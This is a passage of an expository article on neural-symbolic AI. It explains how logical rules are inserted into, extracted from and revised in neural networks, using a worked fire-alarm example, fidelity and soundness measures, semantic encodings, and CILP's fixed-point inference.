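# Extracting and revising the knowledge learned by neural-symbolic models to explain their behaviour

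## Neural networks, logic and the cycle that joins them

Neural-symbolic (or "neurosymbolic") artificial intelligence joins neural networks, which learn from examples, to formal logic, which states knowledge in sentences and derives further sentences from them. The pairing dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced the artificial neuron and conceived of their networks as a kind of logical system (Garcez and Odense, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, 2025). People can write rules into a neural-symbolic model, let training change them, read out what the model has learned (extraction) and correct what is wrong (revision). Researchers pursue extraction and revision because a network can perform well for years while nobody, including its builders, can say which regularities it relies on.

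### What a trained network stores

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A neuron multiplies the value of each neuron that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is its activation. Training presents examples to the network and adjusts the weights slightly to bring its output closer to the desired one. After training, the weights are fixed and hold what the network has learned from the examples, while the activations change with every input.

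A network that models a fire alarm can be small enough to work through by hand. Neuron A stands for smoke and neuron B for a pressed button. Both feed a hidden neuron h, which feeds neuron C, the siren. Every connection has weight 1, and h and C each have a bias of −1. Each of these two neurons takes the value 1 if its weighted inputs plus bias total zero or more, and 0 otherwise. With smoke and no button press, the total for h is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so h switches on, and then so does the siren. With neither, the total is −1 and the siren stays silent. So the siren sounds if there is smoke or someone has pressed the button.

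Suppose that training lowers the two weights into h from 1 to 0.6. Smoke alone then gives h a sum of −0.4, which is too little to activate it, while smoke and button together give 0.2. The "or" has become an "and", so smoke no longer sets off the siren unless someone also presses the button. This rule can't be read from either weight alone, because it depends on how the weights compare with the bias. The size of a change in the weights is also a poor guide to its effect. Lowering them only to 0.99 would have changed the rule in the same way, while raising them to 5 would have left the "or" intact.

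Unlike the alarm, real networks have millions or billions of weights, and most have no named neurons. Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, call a representation localist when each concept has its own identifier, and distributed when a concept is a vector of continuous values. In a network trained on camera images, "smoke" may be a pattern across thousands of neurons that also take part in other patterns. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) notes more generally that it is often unclear how neurons and activations correspond to human meanings.

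### Sentences, interpretations and entailment

Logic starts from atoms, which are statements that contain no smaller statements. "There is smoke" (A), "someone has pressed the button" (B) and "the siren sounds" (C) are atoms. Connectives build larger sentences from atoms: "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if–then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). Two sentences express the alarm's purpose, A → C and B → C. Together with the observation A, they form a knowledge base.

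An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom. Three atoms allow eight interpretations, but six of them conflict with the knowledge base. Those that make A false contradict the observation, and those that make A true and C false break the first rule. The remaining two both have smoke and a siren, and differ only in B, the button. Logicians call these two interpretations "models" of the knowledge base. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and Garcez, 2025) uses "logical model" where a reader might otherwise think of a trained network. A knowledge base entails a sentence if the sentence is true in all of its logical models. This one entails C but neither B nor ¬B.

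The classical A → C counts as true whenever A is false, so a siren sounding in clean air does not violate it. Many neural-symbolic systems use a stricter if-then rule from logic programming, C ← A, which means "make C true if A is true". Anything that no rule makes true counts as false. If the three sentences are run as such a program, A is a fact, the rule makes C true, nothing makes B true, and a single logical model remains. Garcez and Odense step through a network with the same structure as the alarm's and reach the same result. The first update switches on h, the second switches on C, and then nothing changes.

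The choice between the two readings affects what a network does. Tran and colleagues consider setting the "if" neuron to 0. In a network built for the program rule, the "then" neuron goes to about 0. In one built for classical implication, the "then" neuron may settle at either 0 or 1, and the network can also reason backwards, inferring from a silent siren that there is no smoke.

A building with 200 rooms would need 200 copies of A → C. First-order logic states the rule once, as ∀x (Smoke(x) → Siren(x)), which means that for every room x, if there is smoke in x, the siren sounds in x. Smoke and Siren are predicates, and ∀ is the universal quantifier. The existential quantifier ∃ means "there is at least one", as in ∃x Smoke(x). An interpretation must now also supply a domain, the set of things that x ranges over, and specify which members each predicate is true of. A network can no longer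 assign one neuron to each atom, because a domain can be infinite. Garcez and Lamb point out that a single smoky room is enough to learn ∃x Smoke(x), whereas learning a universal sentence would in theory require every instance. A learner therefore has to accept a universal sentence before seeing every instance and be ready to retract it.

### Three places for knowledge

Designers can put rules directly into the weights, as in the alarm example. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) traces this approach to KBANN, a 1990s system that turned if-then rules into network connections, and to its successor CILP. The approach is attractive because the network can be proved to compute exactly the rules it was given, but the proof covers only the network as built. Garcez and Odense concede that the rules may disappear as training on data continues, and the alarm example shows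 how easily this can happen.

Rules can instead be added to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which normally measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The designer adds a penalty for breaking a rule. This requires degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which fuzzy logic supplies. Suppose a network assigns 0.9 to smoke (A) and 0.6 to the siren (C). One common scheme multiplies values for "and" and subtracts from 1 for "not". A → C, read as "not both A and not-C", then has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. The shortfall of 0.36 can be added to the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Logic Tensor Networks, which accept rules in first-order logic, work in a similar way. Garcez and Odense consider it an advantage that such training can find a compromise when data and rules conflict. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) caution in *Challenges, Opportunities,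 and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a penalty permits trade-offs and does not by itself guarantee that the network will follow the rule on the next input.

The remaining option leaves the logic outside the network. The network takes the camera image as input and outputs a probability of 0.9 for smoke, and a separate program holds the rules and derives what follows. DeepProbLog, which attaches neural networks to a probabilistic logic programming language, has this design. The rules stay open to inspection while the system runs, so a user can trace a conclusion to the symbols behind it and correct a wrong one. But as Marra and colleagues say, such a trace is faithful only to the explicit reasoning. It does not explain why the network gave smoke a high probability. The design has also spread well beyond its specialist origins. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles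 for Neurosymbolic AI*, count language models that write Python code and pass it to an interpreter as systems with explicit symbolic reasoning.

How much there is to extract depends on where the model holds its knowledge. If the model has a separate reasoner, its rules are already written down, and perception is the part that is hard to explain. If the rules were introduced through the weights or the loss, researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which rules survived training and what training added.

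### The neural-symbolic cycle

*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, Garcez and colleagues, 2017) arranges the work in a cycle of four steps. Insertion translates background knowledge into the network. The network then learns more from examples. The third step, reasoning, means running the network to compute outputs from inputs with a given set of weights. This counts as reasoning only if the outputs can be shown to follow logically from some set of premises. Finally, extraction turns the trained network back into symbolic sentences, which serve as an explanation, make the system easier to maintain, and can be inserted into another network as its starting knowledge. Garcez and Lamb compare insertion to compiling a readable program into machine code, and extraction to decompiling it.

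Besold and colleagues describe NSCA, a system that Leo de Penning and co-workers built around 2011 to grade learner drivers in a simulator. A typical rule for insertion into the network gives trainees a good mark if they reach an intersection, find traffic coming from the right, and stop. Another rule defines when a car is "approaching" an intersection. Experts' knowledge is vague here because people disagree about how near the car must be, so the rule contains a distance x, whose value the network can learn from data. In the experiment, five students each drove five scenarios, while NSCA received 43 measurements from the simulator and the marks of three instructors. It then computed marks similar to the instructors' own, and the group could extract what it had learned as rules in temporal logic, which has operators for past and future.

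Five students is a very small sample, and Besold and colleagues wanted further evaluation by driving experts with many more trainees. The group later used NSCA to recognise driving styles from sensors in real cars and describe them in rules. In more recent designs, the order of the steps is less fixed. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes a shared store of symbolic knowledge that people may edit at any time, while a software component keeps adding what it finds in new data.

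### One decision or the whole model

"The siren sounded because there was smoke" is a local explanation because it concerns one decision, while "The siren sounds whenever there is smoke or someone presses the button" is global. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both as simple descriptions that approximate the network well, either over all the inputs that matter for the task (global) or only within a chosen distance of a single input (local). A smaller region makes a simple description easier to find but less informative.

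An abductive explanation is a stricter kind of local explanation. It is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, so no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. Suppose the alarm goes off while there is smoke and the button is pressed. Smoke alone is one abductive explanation, and the pressed button alone is another. Each is correct and complete, but neither shows that the other exists.

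Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, build global rules from these local explanations. Their network assigns scientific papers to subjects, using the words in each paper and in the papers linked to it by citation. For each paper, they compute a minimal set of word occurrences that guarantees the predicted subject whichever other words are deleted. On Cora, a standard collection of 2,708 papers, the median set has 32 members and the largest has 2,426. A decision tree trained on these sets to reproduce the network's predictions then yields 77 rules with about eight conditions each. The guarantee holds for each paper's own explanation but not for the 77 rules.

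These 77 rules may not be easier to grasp than the network. Garcez and Lamb acknowledge that a large knowledge base, as a whole, may be no more explainable than a large network. They still prefer the knowledge base for explaining a single decision, because it offers a proof that one can follow line by line.

### Fidelity, accuracy and stronger guarantees

Rules can summarise a network badly, so researchers measure their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share of cases in which an answer is right. If a network is wrong on 30 of 100 cases and the rules agree with it on 95, the rules have 95% fidelity and the network has 70% accuracy. The rules' own accuracy is between 65% and 75%, depending on how many of the five disagreements introduce errors and how many correct them. To explain the network, the rules should reproduce its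 30 mistakes, because rules that corrected them would not describe its actual behaviour.

Cavalcante and Rocha report that the network is 74.4% accurate on Cora and that their rules are 90.7% faithful to it. On Citeseer, a similar collection, the figures are 61.7% and 83.5%. An earlier method, LogicXGNN, needed 318 rules on Cora and reached 78.6% fidelity. The comparison favours the new rules, but their conditions refer to words in a paper's abductive explanation, and computing that explanation requires the network and its prediction. The rules therefore cannot replace the network on a new paper, and some of the agreement may come from hints about the answer in the explanation.

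Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. Suppose that extraction from the original alarm returns the rule "the siren sounds if and only if there is smoke". This rule agrees with the network on three of the four possible inputs and is wrong when the button is pressed in clean air, so its fidelity is 75%. On a log where that case makes up one in 100 entries, its fidelity is 99%.

Extraction is sound if everything extracted holds of the network on every input, and complete if it leaves out nothing that holds, so neither property varies with the sample. The rule "If there is smoke, the siren sounds" is sound on its own but far from complete, since it omits the button. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) describes the ideal in practice as rules that never mispredict the network, with at least one rule that settles the output for every input. Four inputs are easy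 to check by hand, but forty yes-or-no inputs allow about a trillion combinations. Wurm proves that checking whether rules hold is co-NP-complete for common kinds of network. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly establish in every case that none exists.

Garcez and Lamb rank soundness above fidelity, but expect that in practice a measured fidelity may be all that anyone can get. They object that many newer explanation methods had stopped reporting even fidelity, so an explanation could look excellent without explaining the network in question.

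## Why reading out a network's knowledge presupposes that it can reason

Even if rules match a network's outputs on every input tested, it may still be unclear whether the network knows them. The argument for tying extraction to reasoning starts from this difference between knowing rules and merely behaving in agreement with them.

### The argument

Knowledge differs from a list of stored answers because it has consequences that nobody needs to have written down. A technician could copy the fire alarm's behaviour into a table with four rows, one for each combination of smoke and button, and look up whether the siren sounds. The sentence "if there is smoke, the siren sounds" covers only two of those rows, but it can be combined with other sentences. Together with "if the siren sounds, the doors unlock", it implies that the doors unlock when there is smoke, although no row of the table mentions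 doors.

Suppose that a bigger network controls both sirens and doors, and that extraction returns the sentences "If there is smoke, the siren sounds" and "If the siren sounds, the doors unlock". Anyone who presents both as part of what the network knows is also claiming that the network unlocks the doors when there is smoke, even though the extraction may never have examined that case. If there is smoke and the doors stay locked, one of the sentences is false of the network, because either the siren did not sound or it sounded without the doors unlocking.

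To check such a commitment, we must decide when a state of the network makes a sentence true and which of its states count. Until we make both decisions, the claim that "these sentences hold of the network" has no definite meaning, and we can't ask whether the network conforms to logical consequence. Extraction therefore needs a defined sense in which the network reasons, even if that sense turns out to be minimal.

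"Can reason" may mean at least three things. A network respects entailment if the states it settles into never make premises true and their consequence false. It carries out inference if, given premises as input, it computes what follows from them. Or the network does neither, and an outside reasoner, such as a logic program, draws the consequences.

The premise that knowledge has consequences requires only that something be able to draw them, and an outside reasoner can do that. The commitment about the doors requires more, because a logic program would derive "smoke unlocks the doors" from the two sentences whatever the network did. The network's own states must respect entailment, though they could do so without any inference, as a long table would if its rows happened to match what the sentences entail.

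Only stronger claims require inference inside the network. Examples are that the network unlocked the doors because it reasoned from smoke to siren and from siren to doors, or that correcting one piece of its knowledge will also correct what follows from it. The second claim fails for a table, where changing one row leaves the others unchanged. Tran and colleagues allow the reasoning to take place inside or outside the network, but insist that researchers formalise it in either case.

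### When a network encodes a knowledge base

In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) ask what it means for a network to encode a logical sentence. Their answer, which Garcez and Odense restate more briefly, has three parts.

An encoding map assigns each network state the set of interpretations that fit it. If neuron A is at 1 and neuron B is at 0, the usual map gives all interpretations in which A is true and B is false, whatever values they give other atoms. Hidden neurons do not affect the map.

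Only the stable states count. In a network without loops, these are the pairs of input and output. In a network with loops, they are the states that the network ends up in or keeps returning to, so despite their name they may form an endless cycle.

Finally, an aggregation function merges the sets of interpretations that belong to the stable states into a single set, usually by union or intersection.

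M(N) denotes this single set for the network N, and M(L) denotes the set of all logical models of a knowledge base L. N is a "neural model" of L if M(N) is not empty and lies within M(L). It is a "semantic encoding" of L if, in addition, L entails a sentence exactly when that sentence is true throughout M(N). For example, a network that always settles with A and B both true is a neural model of the sentence "A and B are either both true or both false", but not a semantic encoding of it, because A is true throughout M(N) and the sentence does not entail A. In extraction terms, L is sound for any neural model of it, and both sound and complete for a semantic encoding.

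The usual way to prove a semantic encoding is to show that M(N) and M(L) are the same set. Odense and d'Avila Garcez do not require this in their definition because it would exclude much of first-order logic. A first-order knowledge base with an infinite logical model also has models of every larger infinite size, and together these are too many to form a set, so no network could match them.

The commitment about the doors follows from these definitions. If L entails a further sentence, that sentence is true in every logical model of L, and so in everything in M(N). A neural model of L therefore satisfies all of L's consequences, including those nobody has thought of. The only difficulty is showing that a given network is a neural model of L.

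Both papers use the example of a network with two neurons, A and B. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and one of weight −1.5 to the other. As in the alarm example, a neuron takes the value 1 if its total is zero or more.

| State now (A, B) | Total for A | Total for B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
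| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |

Wherever it starts, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see alternately as extending outward and inward, both of which are valid. The state (1, 1) stands for the interpretations in which A and B are true, and (0, 0) for those in which both are false. Their union contains exactly the logical models of "A and B, or neither", so the network is a semantic encoding of that sentence. Their intersection is empty, because no interpretation makes A both true and false. The definition has to exclude the empty set, which is a subset of M(L) for every L and would therefore make the network a neural model of every L.

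Intersection is the right choice when each state settles only some of the facts. Another example from Odense and d'Avila Garcez, adapted here to the alarm, has four rooms. Two neurons identify the room, with one combination of values for each, and two more give the truth values of Smoke and Siren in that room. Each stable state settles the facts for one room and leaves the other three open. The four states' sets of interpretations have only one interpretation in common, which has smoke and siren in three rooms and neither in the fourth, and so makes ∀x (Smoke(x) ↔ Siren(x)) true.

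Odense and d'Avila Garcez write that a semantic encoding "can be used to perform logical inference". This is right in the sense that someone who inspects all the stable states can tell what L entails, but the network will not necessarily return the consequence when given a premise. Suppose we hold neuron A of the two-neuron network at 0. The total for B is then 2 or 1, so B settles at 1, even though "A and B, or neither" and "not A" together entail "not B". If we hold A at 1, B switches on and off forever. The network respects entailment perfectly when neither neuron is held fixed, but it does not carry out this inference. Showing that a network can carry out inference takes a separate proof, like those researchers have given for CILP and Logical Boltzmann Machines.

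### Degrees of fit

Few trained networks fit a knowledge base exactly, so the framework also allows for degrees of fit. A fidelity measure takes a network, its encoding map, its aggregation function and a knowledge base, and returns a number from 0 to 1. It must return 1 if and only if the network is a neural model of the knowledge base.

One version of the measure uses fuzzy logic. Suppose L requires "A or B" to be true to degree at least 0.75 and "not A or not B" to degree at least 0.5, where "or" takes the larger of two values. In state (1, 1), the two-neuron network meets the first requirement, but "not A or not B" has the value 0, which is 0.5 too low, so the state scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In state (0, 0), "A or B" falls short by 0.75, so the state scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The measure takes the lowest score, 0.25.

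Another version computes the probability that the network represents a logical model of L. If three output neurons give Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ independent probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the probability of the sentence "Y₁ and Y₂ and not Y₃" is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

When fidelity is below 1, a network may satisfy premises well but their consequence badly. In the doctoral thesis *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, Wagner (2022) counts a formula as proved by a network when its degree of truth exceeds a threshold between 0.5 and 1. The earlier example had values of 0.9 for smoke, 0.6 for the siren and 0.64 for "if smoke, then siren". With a threshold of 0.62, the network proves that there is smoke and that smoke implies the siren, but not that the siren sounds.

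High fidelity for each extracted rule does not justify long chains of reasoning from the rules, because small errors add up. If ten rules each hold in 95% of a network's states, all ten may hold together in as few as 50%, and a conclusion that depends on all of them could be false in the other half.

### The Wordstar problem

The discussion so far has taken the encoding map as given. If researchers can choose it freely, the definitions become worthless. For example, a network with a single stable state becomes a semantic encoding of a country's tax code if researchers map that state to the set of the tax code's logical models, without changing any weights. The same network can encode every other consistent knowledge base in the same way.

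Garcez and Odense name the problem after an example from the philosopher John Searle, who wrote that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, a word-processing program. If we can match physical states to computational states however we like, a large enough wall has states to match any program. Searle was arguing against the theory that the mind is a computation, and Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about physical systems in general. If the map used in extraction were chosen as freely, it would guarantee that the network conformed to entailment, so that conformity would not show that the network can reason.

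The strictest of several available restrictions lets each atom depend on only one neuron ("neurons as atoms") and uses the same translation from activations to truth values for every neuron. This rules out some encodings. In the two-neuron network, for example, A and B have equal values in both stable states, so no map that meets this restriction can make the network encode "exactly one of A and B".

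But the restriction leaves open which activation counts as true. If we read 0 as true and 1 as false in the original alarm, the siren neuron is "true" only if smoke and button are both "true", so the "or" becomes an "and". Grounding from outside the network rules out this reading, since neuron A is connected to a smoke detector that sends 1 when there is smoke.

The "neurons as atoms" map is also too strict for infinite domains. In the more permissive "distributed atoms" map, which the four-room example uses, some neurons specify the objects and others give the truth values of predicates. In a network that compares two images, the domain is the set of possible images, and the data determine what the variables range over. This works well for inputs and labelled outputs, but it does not specify what a pattern in a hidden layer stands for.

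Odense and d'Avila Garcez also mention continuity, which means that small changes in the network's state correspond to small changes in the interpretations, and monotonicity, which means that truth values never fall as the network updates. Neither condition rules out the trick on its own, because a map that sends every state to the tax code's logical models satisfies both.

Garcez and Odense favour requiring that an encoding be useful, an idea adapted from philosophers who hold that a computation in the brain must benefit the organism. For a network, this means the encoding should bear on its ability to learn its dataset. An encoding of the tax code doesn't meet this condition in a network that recognises smoke. They concede that nobody has yet produced general criteria for when an encoding map is relevant in this way.

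The problem has since appeared in experiments on language models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, copy part of its internal state into a run on another input, and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A map translates between the internal state and the algorithm's variables.

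Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may take any form, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. One experiment used untrained language models, with random weights, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a sufficiently flexible map, the predictions were correct 100% of the time.

Most researchers use linear maps, which avoid this result. But using them assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that simpler maps sufficed as training progressed, which suggests testing the same kind of map on an untrained network as a control. If it works equally well there, its success reveals nothing about what the network learned in training. Anyone who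 extracts rules through a map also needs a reason for choosing that map that doesn't depend on the rules it yields.

### Putting the reasoner inside the system

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, argue for automated reasoning by considering what users must otherwise work out themselves. They distinguish three kinds of system. Opaque systems give no insight into their mechanisms, interpretable systems have mechanisms that users can analyse mathematically, and comprehensible systems emit symbols that help users explain a conclusion. A comprehensible alarm might display "smoke, heat" next to "fire", but the user still has to infer how the symbols lead to the conclusion. Doran and colleagues therefore add a fourth kind, the "truly explainable" system, which uses automated reasoning to produce the complete explanation itself.

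In *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) accept the goal but find a gap in the design. In the architecture they attribute to Doran and colleagues, a neural network produces the output and some high-level features, and a reasoner uses a knowledge base written by people to connect the two in ordinary language. If the connection fails, the network has probably made a mistake. But a successful connection does not necessarily show how the network reached its output. A network may report a fire because the picture is orange, while the reasoner explains that there is smoke and that smoke indicates fire. The rule is true, but the network did not use it. Bennetot and colleagues say that such an explanation describes what the network should have learned rather than what it did learn.

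One remedy is to let the reasoner compute the final output from the features. The explanation then matches the decision, but the system loses whatever the network could have done beyond those features, and the explanation doesn't show why the network detected them. Bennetot and colleagues prefer to require that the knowledge base emerge from the network itself and that the symbolic part constrain the network so that its predictions improve.

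The knowledge base must emerge from the network because an outside reasoner explains a network only if its sentences are true of that network. The knowledge base must also constrain the network. This second requirement serves to correct the network, and it can undermine the explanation. In the proposal, rules extracted from one network shape the training of a second. Those rules describe the first network, so someone has to repeat the extraction on the second before claiming that they describe it too.

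Their example is a system that writes image captions and may call anyone near a park bench a senior. It would use word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together, to find words it is likely to confuse, such as "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior". Extra terms in the loss would then push it to give these words equal probabilities when the image contains no relevant evidence. In 2019 this was a design without experimental results. The word lists show which words the network may confuse, but not how it chooses between them.

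### Testing trained networks for deduction

Whether training produces networks that respect entailment is an empirical question. Wagner distinguishes reasoning during learning from reasoning about what has been learned, and argues that explanation depends on the latter. Wagner tests both in the thesis using Logic Tensor Networks, which are trained to make a set of first-order axioms as true as possible. The test is to derive the axioms' consequences symbolically and count how many the trained network gets right.

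The first task used a taxonomy of 24 classes and 22 direct subclass facts, such as "dogs are mammals". Under the axioms, no class is a subclass of itself, no two classes are subclasses of each other, and the relation is transitive, meaning that a subclass of a class's subclass is also a subclass of that class. Wagner scored the results by F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the network accepts, and has a maximum of 1.

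The network scored 0.635 when trained on positive facts alone. It accepted every true subclass pair, but more than half of the pairs it accepted were wrong. Adding negative facts raised the score to 0.968. Wagner obtained these negative facts by assuming complete knowledge and using the transitive closure, the full list of direct and indirect subclass pairs. Because a procedure outside the network had already drawn the consequences, the high score is weaker evidence that the network could draw them itself.

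The second task used a family tree of 17 people, with 22 parent facts. Of the 289 possible pairs, 46 were true pairs of ancestor and descendant. Wagner added axioms in four rounds and compared the network with two symbolic systems: Prolog, which treats as false anything it cannot prove, and Coq, a theorem prover that leaves such cases undecided.

| Round | Network's F1 | Prolog's F1 | True ancestor pairs that Coq could prove |
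|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.647 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.647 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.647 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.884 | 1 | 46 |

After the first round, the network almost completely satisfied its four training axioms and four others it had not been trained on. A network can do this without deduction, because answering "yes" for every pair satisfies any axiom with a positive conclusion, such as "every parent is an ancestor". When Wagner queried two axioms with negative conclusions, one of which rules out a third parent, the network satisfied them only to about 37%. It was treating most unknown pairs as parent and child. Adding such axioms in later rounds removed many of the false answers, and the final score exceeded the 0.85 that Federico Bianchi and Pascal Hitzler had reported for the same task in 2019.

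In the third round, the axioms and facts entailed only 22 of the 46 ancestor pairs, yet the network accepted about 42. Wagner counts this as a strength, since the network outperformed the symbolic systems when information was incomplete. But about 20 of its correct answers cannot have been deductions, because they did not follow from what it had been given. In the fourth round, the axioms and facts entailed all 46 pairs, and Prolog derived them all. The network missed about three and accepted about eight false pairs. A single F1 score does not show that the network generalised well from incomplete knowledge but made errors in deduction when its knowledge was complete.

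Wagner also shows how a network's architecture can produce what looks like deduction. If a network sorts inputs into A and B with a softmax, an output layer that makes the two values add up to 1, then "not A, therefore B" holds for every input whatever the network has learned, even for a picture that belongs to neither class.

These networks were tiny, with two learned numbers for each class or person, so their scores are a poor guide to large models. But the difficulty of interpreting scores is more general. Tran and colleagues (2025) want neural-symbolic systems to come with guarantees of correct reasoning, not just benchmark scores. The family tree example shows why, since a good score may come from deduction, a lucky generalisation or a tendency to output yes.

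### Rules from networks that do not reason

One objection to this argument is that extraction does not seem to presuppose any ability to reason. TREPAN, a method from the 1990s, builds a decision tree from a network's answers without looking at its weights, so it would extract rules just as well from a system that does nothing anyone would call reasoning.

The extracted rules, however, primarily describe the network's behaviour. Astronomers describe the orbits of planets with equations without concluding that the planets know the equations. A description can still be very useful. A bank that learns that its network rejects nearly all applicants from one district has reason to act, whatever process inside the network led to the rejections. Wagner concedes that extraction techniques only approximate the relation between inputs and outputs, with no way to force the extracted rules to follow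 the network's own logic.

The better a description of a network is, the closer it comes to capturing what the network knows. If someone proves that a set of rules holds of a network on every input, and the encoding map is well grounded, then the network is a neural model of the rules, and everything they entail also holds of it. So a black-box method, at its best, shows that the network respects entailment, which is all that the commitment about the doors required. The argument therefore survives the objection, but only if "reason" means no more than respecting entailment. If the rules have only been tested on a sample, their consequences for other inputs are predictions, which may be false of the network.

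If extracted rules give the same answers as a model, that does not show that the model uses them in its computation. TREPAN would return the same tree for the alarm network and for the four-row table. But the network has a hidden neuron h that switches on for smoke or button. Lowering h's bias from −1 to −2 stops the siren from responding to smoke alone and to the button alone. The table has no such part, so making the same change there requires editing two separate rows.

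## Networks proved to carry out logical inference

Wagner had to judge from test scores whether a trained network was deducing its answers. Another approach is to derive the weights from a set of rules and prove in advance that the resulting network carries out inference with those rules. In CILP (1999), each round of updates is a step of inference. The Logical Boltzmann Machine (2021) searches for the states that are logical models of its rules.

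### Applying rules until nothing changes

Logic programs suit neural networks because a program runs by repeating one simple procedure, which logicians call its consequence operator. The operator takes any interpretation and returns a new one, in which an atom is true if it is the conclusion of some rule whose conditions are all true in the original interpretation, and false otherwise. Repeating this often leads to a fixed point, an interpretation that the operator returns unchanged. The fixed points are the program's logical models.

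According to *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Hölldobler and Kalinke built a network in 1994 that computed this operator and so settled in a state corresponding to a logical model of the program. CILP (Connectionist Inductive Logic Programming) kept the idea but replaced the neurons' on-off step function with a smooth one, which allows standard training algorithms to adjust the weights.

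*Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes how to translate logical rules into a network. Input and output neurons stand for atoms, and each rule has one hidden neuron between them. A rule's neuron switches on only if all the rule's conditions hold, including negated ones. An output neuron switches on only if the neuron for at least one rule that concludes its atom has switched on. The network then feeds its outputs back in as the next inputs.

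On-off neurons can implement logical rules with simple weights. A rule's neuron gets weight 1 from each plain condition, weight −1 from each negated condition, and a bias of minus the number of plain conditions. It turns on when the total is at least 0. For "the siren sounds if there is smoke and no maintenance work", the total is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 when there is smoke and no maintenance work, and −1 or lower in every other case. An output neuron gets weight 1 from each of its rules and a bias of −1, so any one rule is enough to turn it on.

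The alarm program "C if A; C if B; A" needs three rule neurons. The fact A has no conditions, so its neuron has a total of 0 and is always on. No rule concludes B, so the output neuron for B receives only its bias of −1 and stays off. Starting with every atom false, the network runs as follows.

| Round | A, B, C going in | Rule neurons that switch on | A, B, C coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | "A" | 1, 0, 0 |
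| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | "A", "C if A" | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | "A", "C if A" | 1, 0, 1 |

Round 3 changes nothing, so the network has reached the fixed point: smoke, no button press, siren.

The network also reaches the correct state from a wrong start. Suppose it starts with no smoke (A), a pressed button (B) and a sounding siren (C), or (0, 1, 1). In round 1, the fact switches A on, "C if B" keeps C on, and B goes off because nothing supports it. In round 2, C stays on because of "C if A". Odense and d'Avila Garcez start a more compact network, with a single hidden neuron, from the same state. Its siren neuron turns off for one update, then turns on and stays on.

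### What the theorem requires

Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that a network of this kind is a semantic encoding of its program under three conditions. Every logical model of the program must correspond to some state of the network. Updating the network must have the same effect on the interpretation as applying the consequence operator. Both the operator and the network must always converge to a fixed point.

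If an interpretation is a logical model, the operator does not change it, so a network that starts in a matching state keeps representing that interpretation until the network settles. Conversely, if the network has settled, the operator does not change the interpretation it represents, so that interpretation is a logical model. The network's stable states therefore match the program's logical models exactly.

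CILP can also take premises as input. Holding the input neuron A at 1 has the same effect as adding the fact A to the program, so the network can compute what follows from smoke without changing its weights. The two-neuron network that alternated between (0, 0) and (1, 1) could not do this, although it was also a semantic encoding.

The convergence condition can fail. The program "C if not C" makes the siren neuron switch on and off forever. "C if C" has two fixed points, one with the siren on and one with it off, and the network stays in whichever it starts in. Besold and colleagues state the guarantee for acceptable programs, a class that includes every program whose rules contain no loops.

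Programs with variables are harder because they may have infinitely many atoms. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes how Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr dealt with this in 1999 by encoding an interpretation as a single number. The atoms are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each true atom n adds 4⁻ⁿ to the total. If only atoms 1 and 3 are true, the interpretation becomes 1/4 + 1/64, or about 0.266. The consequence operator then maps numbers to numbers, and for acyclic programs a three-layer network can approximate it to any desired accuracy. But atom 10 adds only about a millionth, so a tiny error in the total can change its truth value. Hölldobler and colleagues also acknowledged that their result gives no practical way to build the network for a particular program.

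### How training erases the rules

The theorem holds only until training changes CILP's weights. Standard training reduces the error on the examples, but that error does not measure whether the network still follows its original rules.

Training can remove a rule even if no example contradicts it. Suppose engineers remove the fact A from the alarm program, so that smoke becomes an ordinary input, and train the network on a log of false alarms from cooking, all labelled "no siren", in which nobody pressed the button. Training can reduce the error by lowering the bias of the siren's output neuron from −1 to −1.2. Smoke alone then gives this neuron 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the false alarms stop. But "C if B" feeds the same neuron, so the button alone now also gives −0.2 and no longer sets off the siren, even though it was never pressed in the training data. Only smoke and button together, at 2 −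 1.2 = 0.8, still set off the siren.

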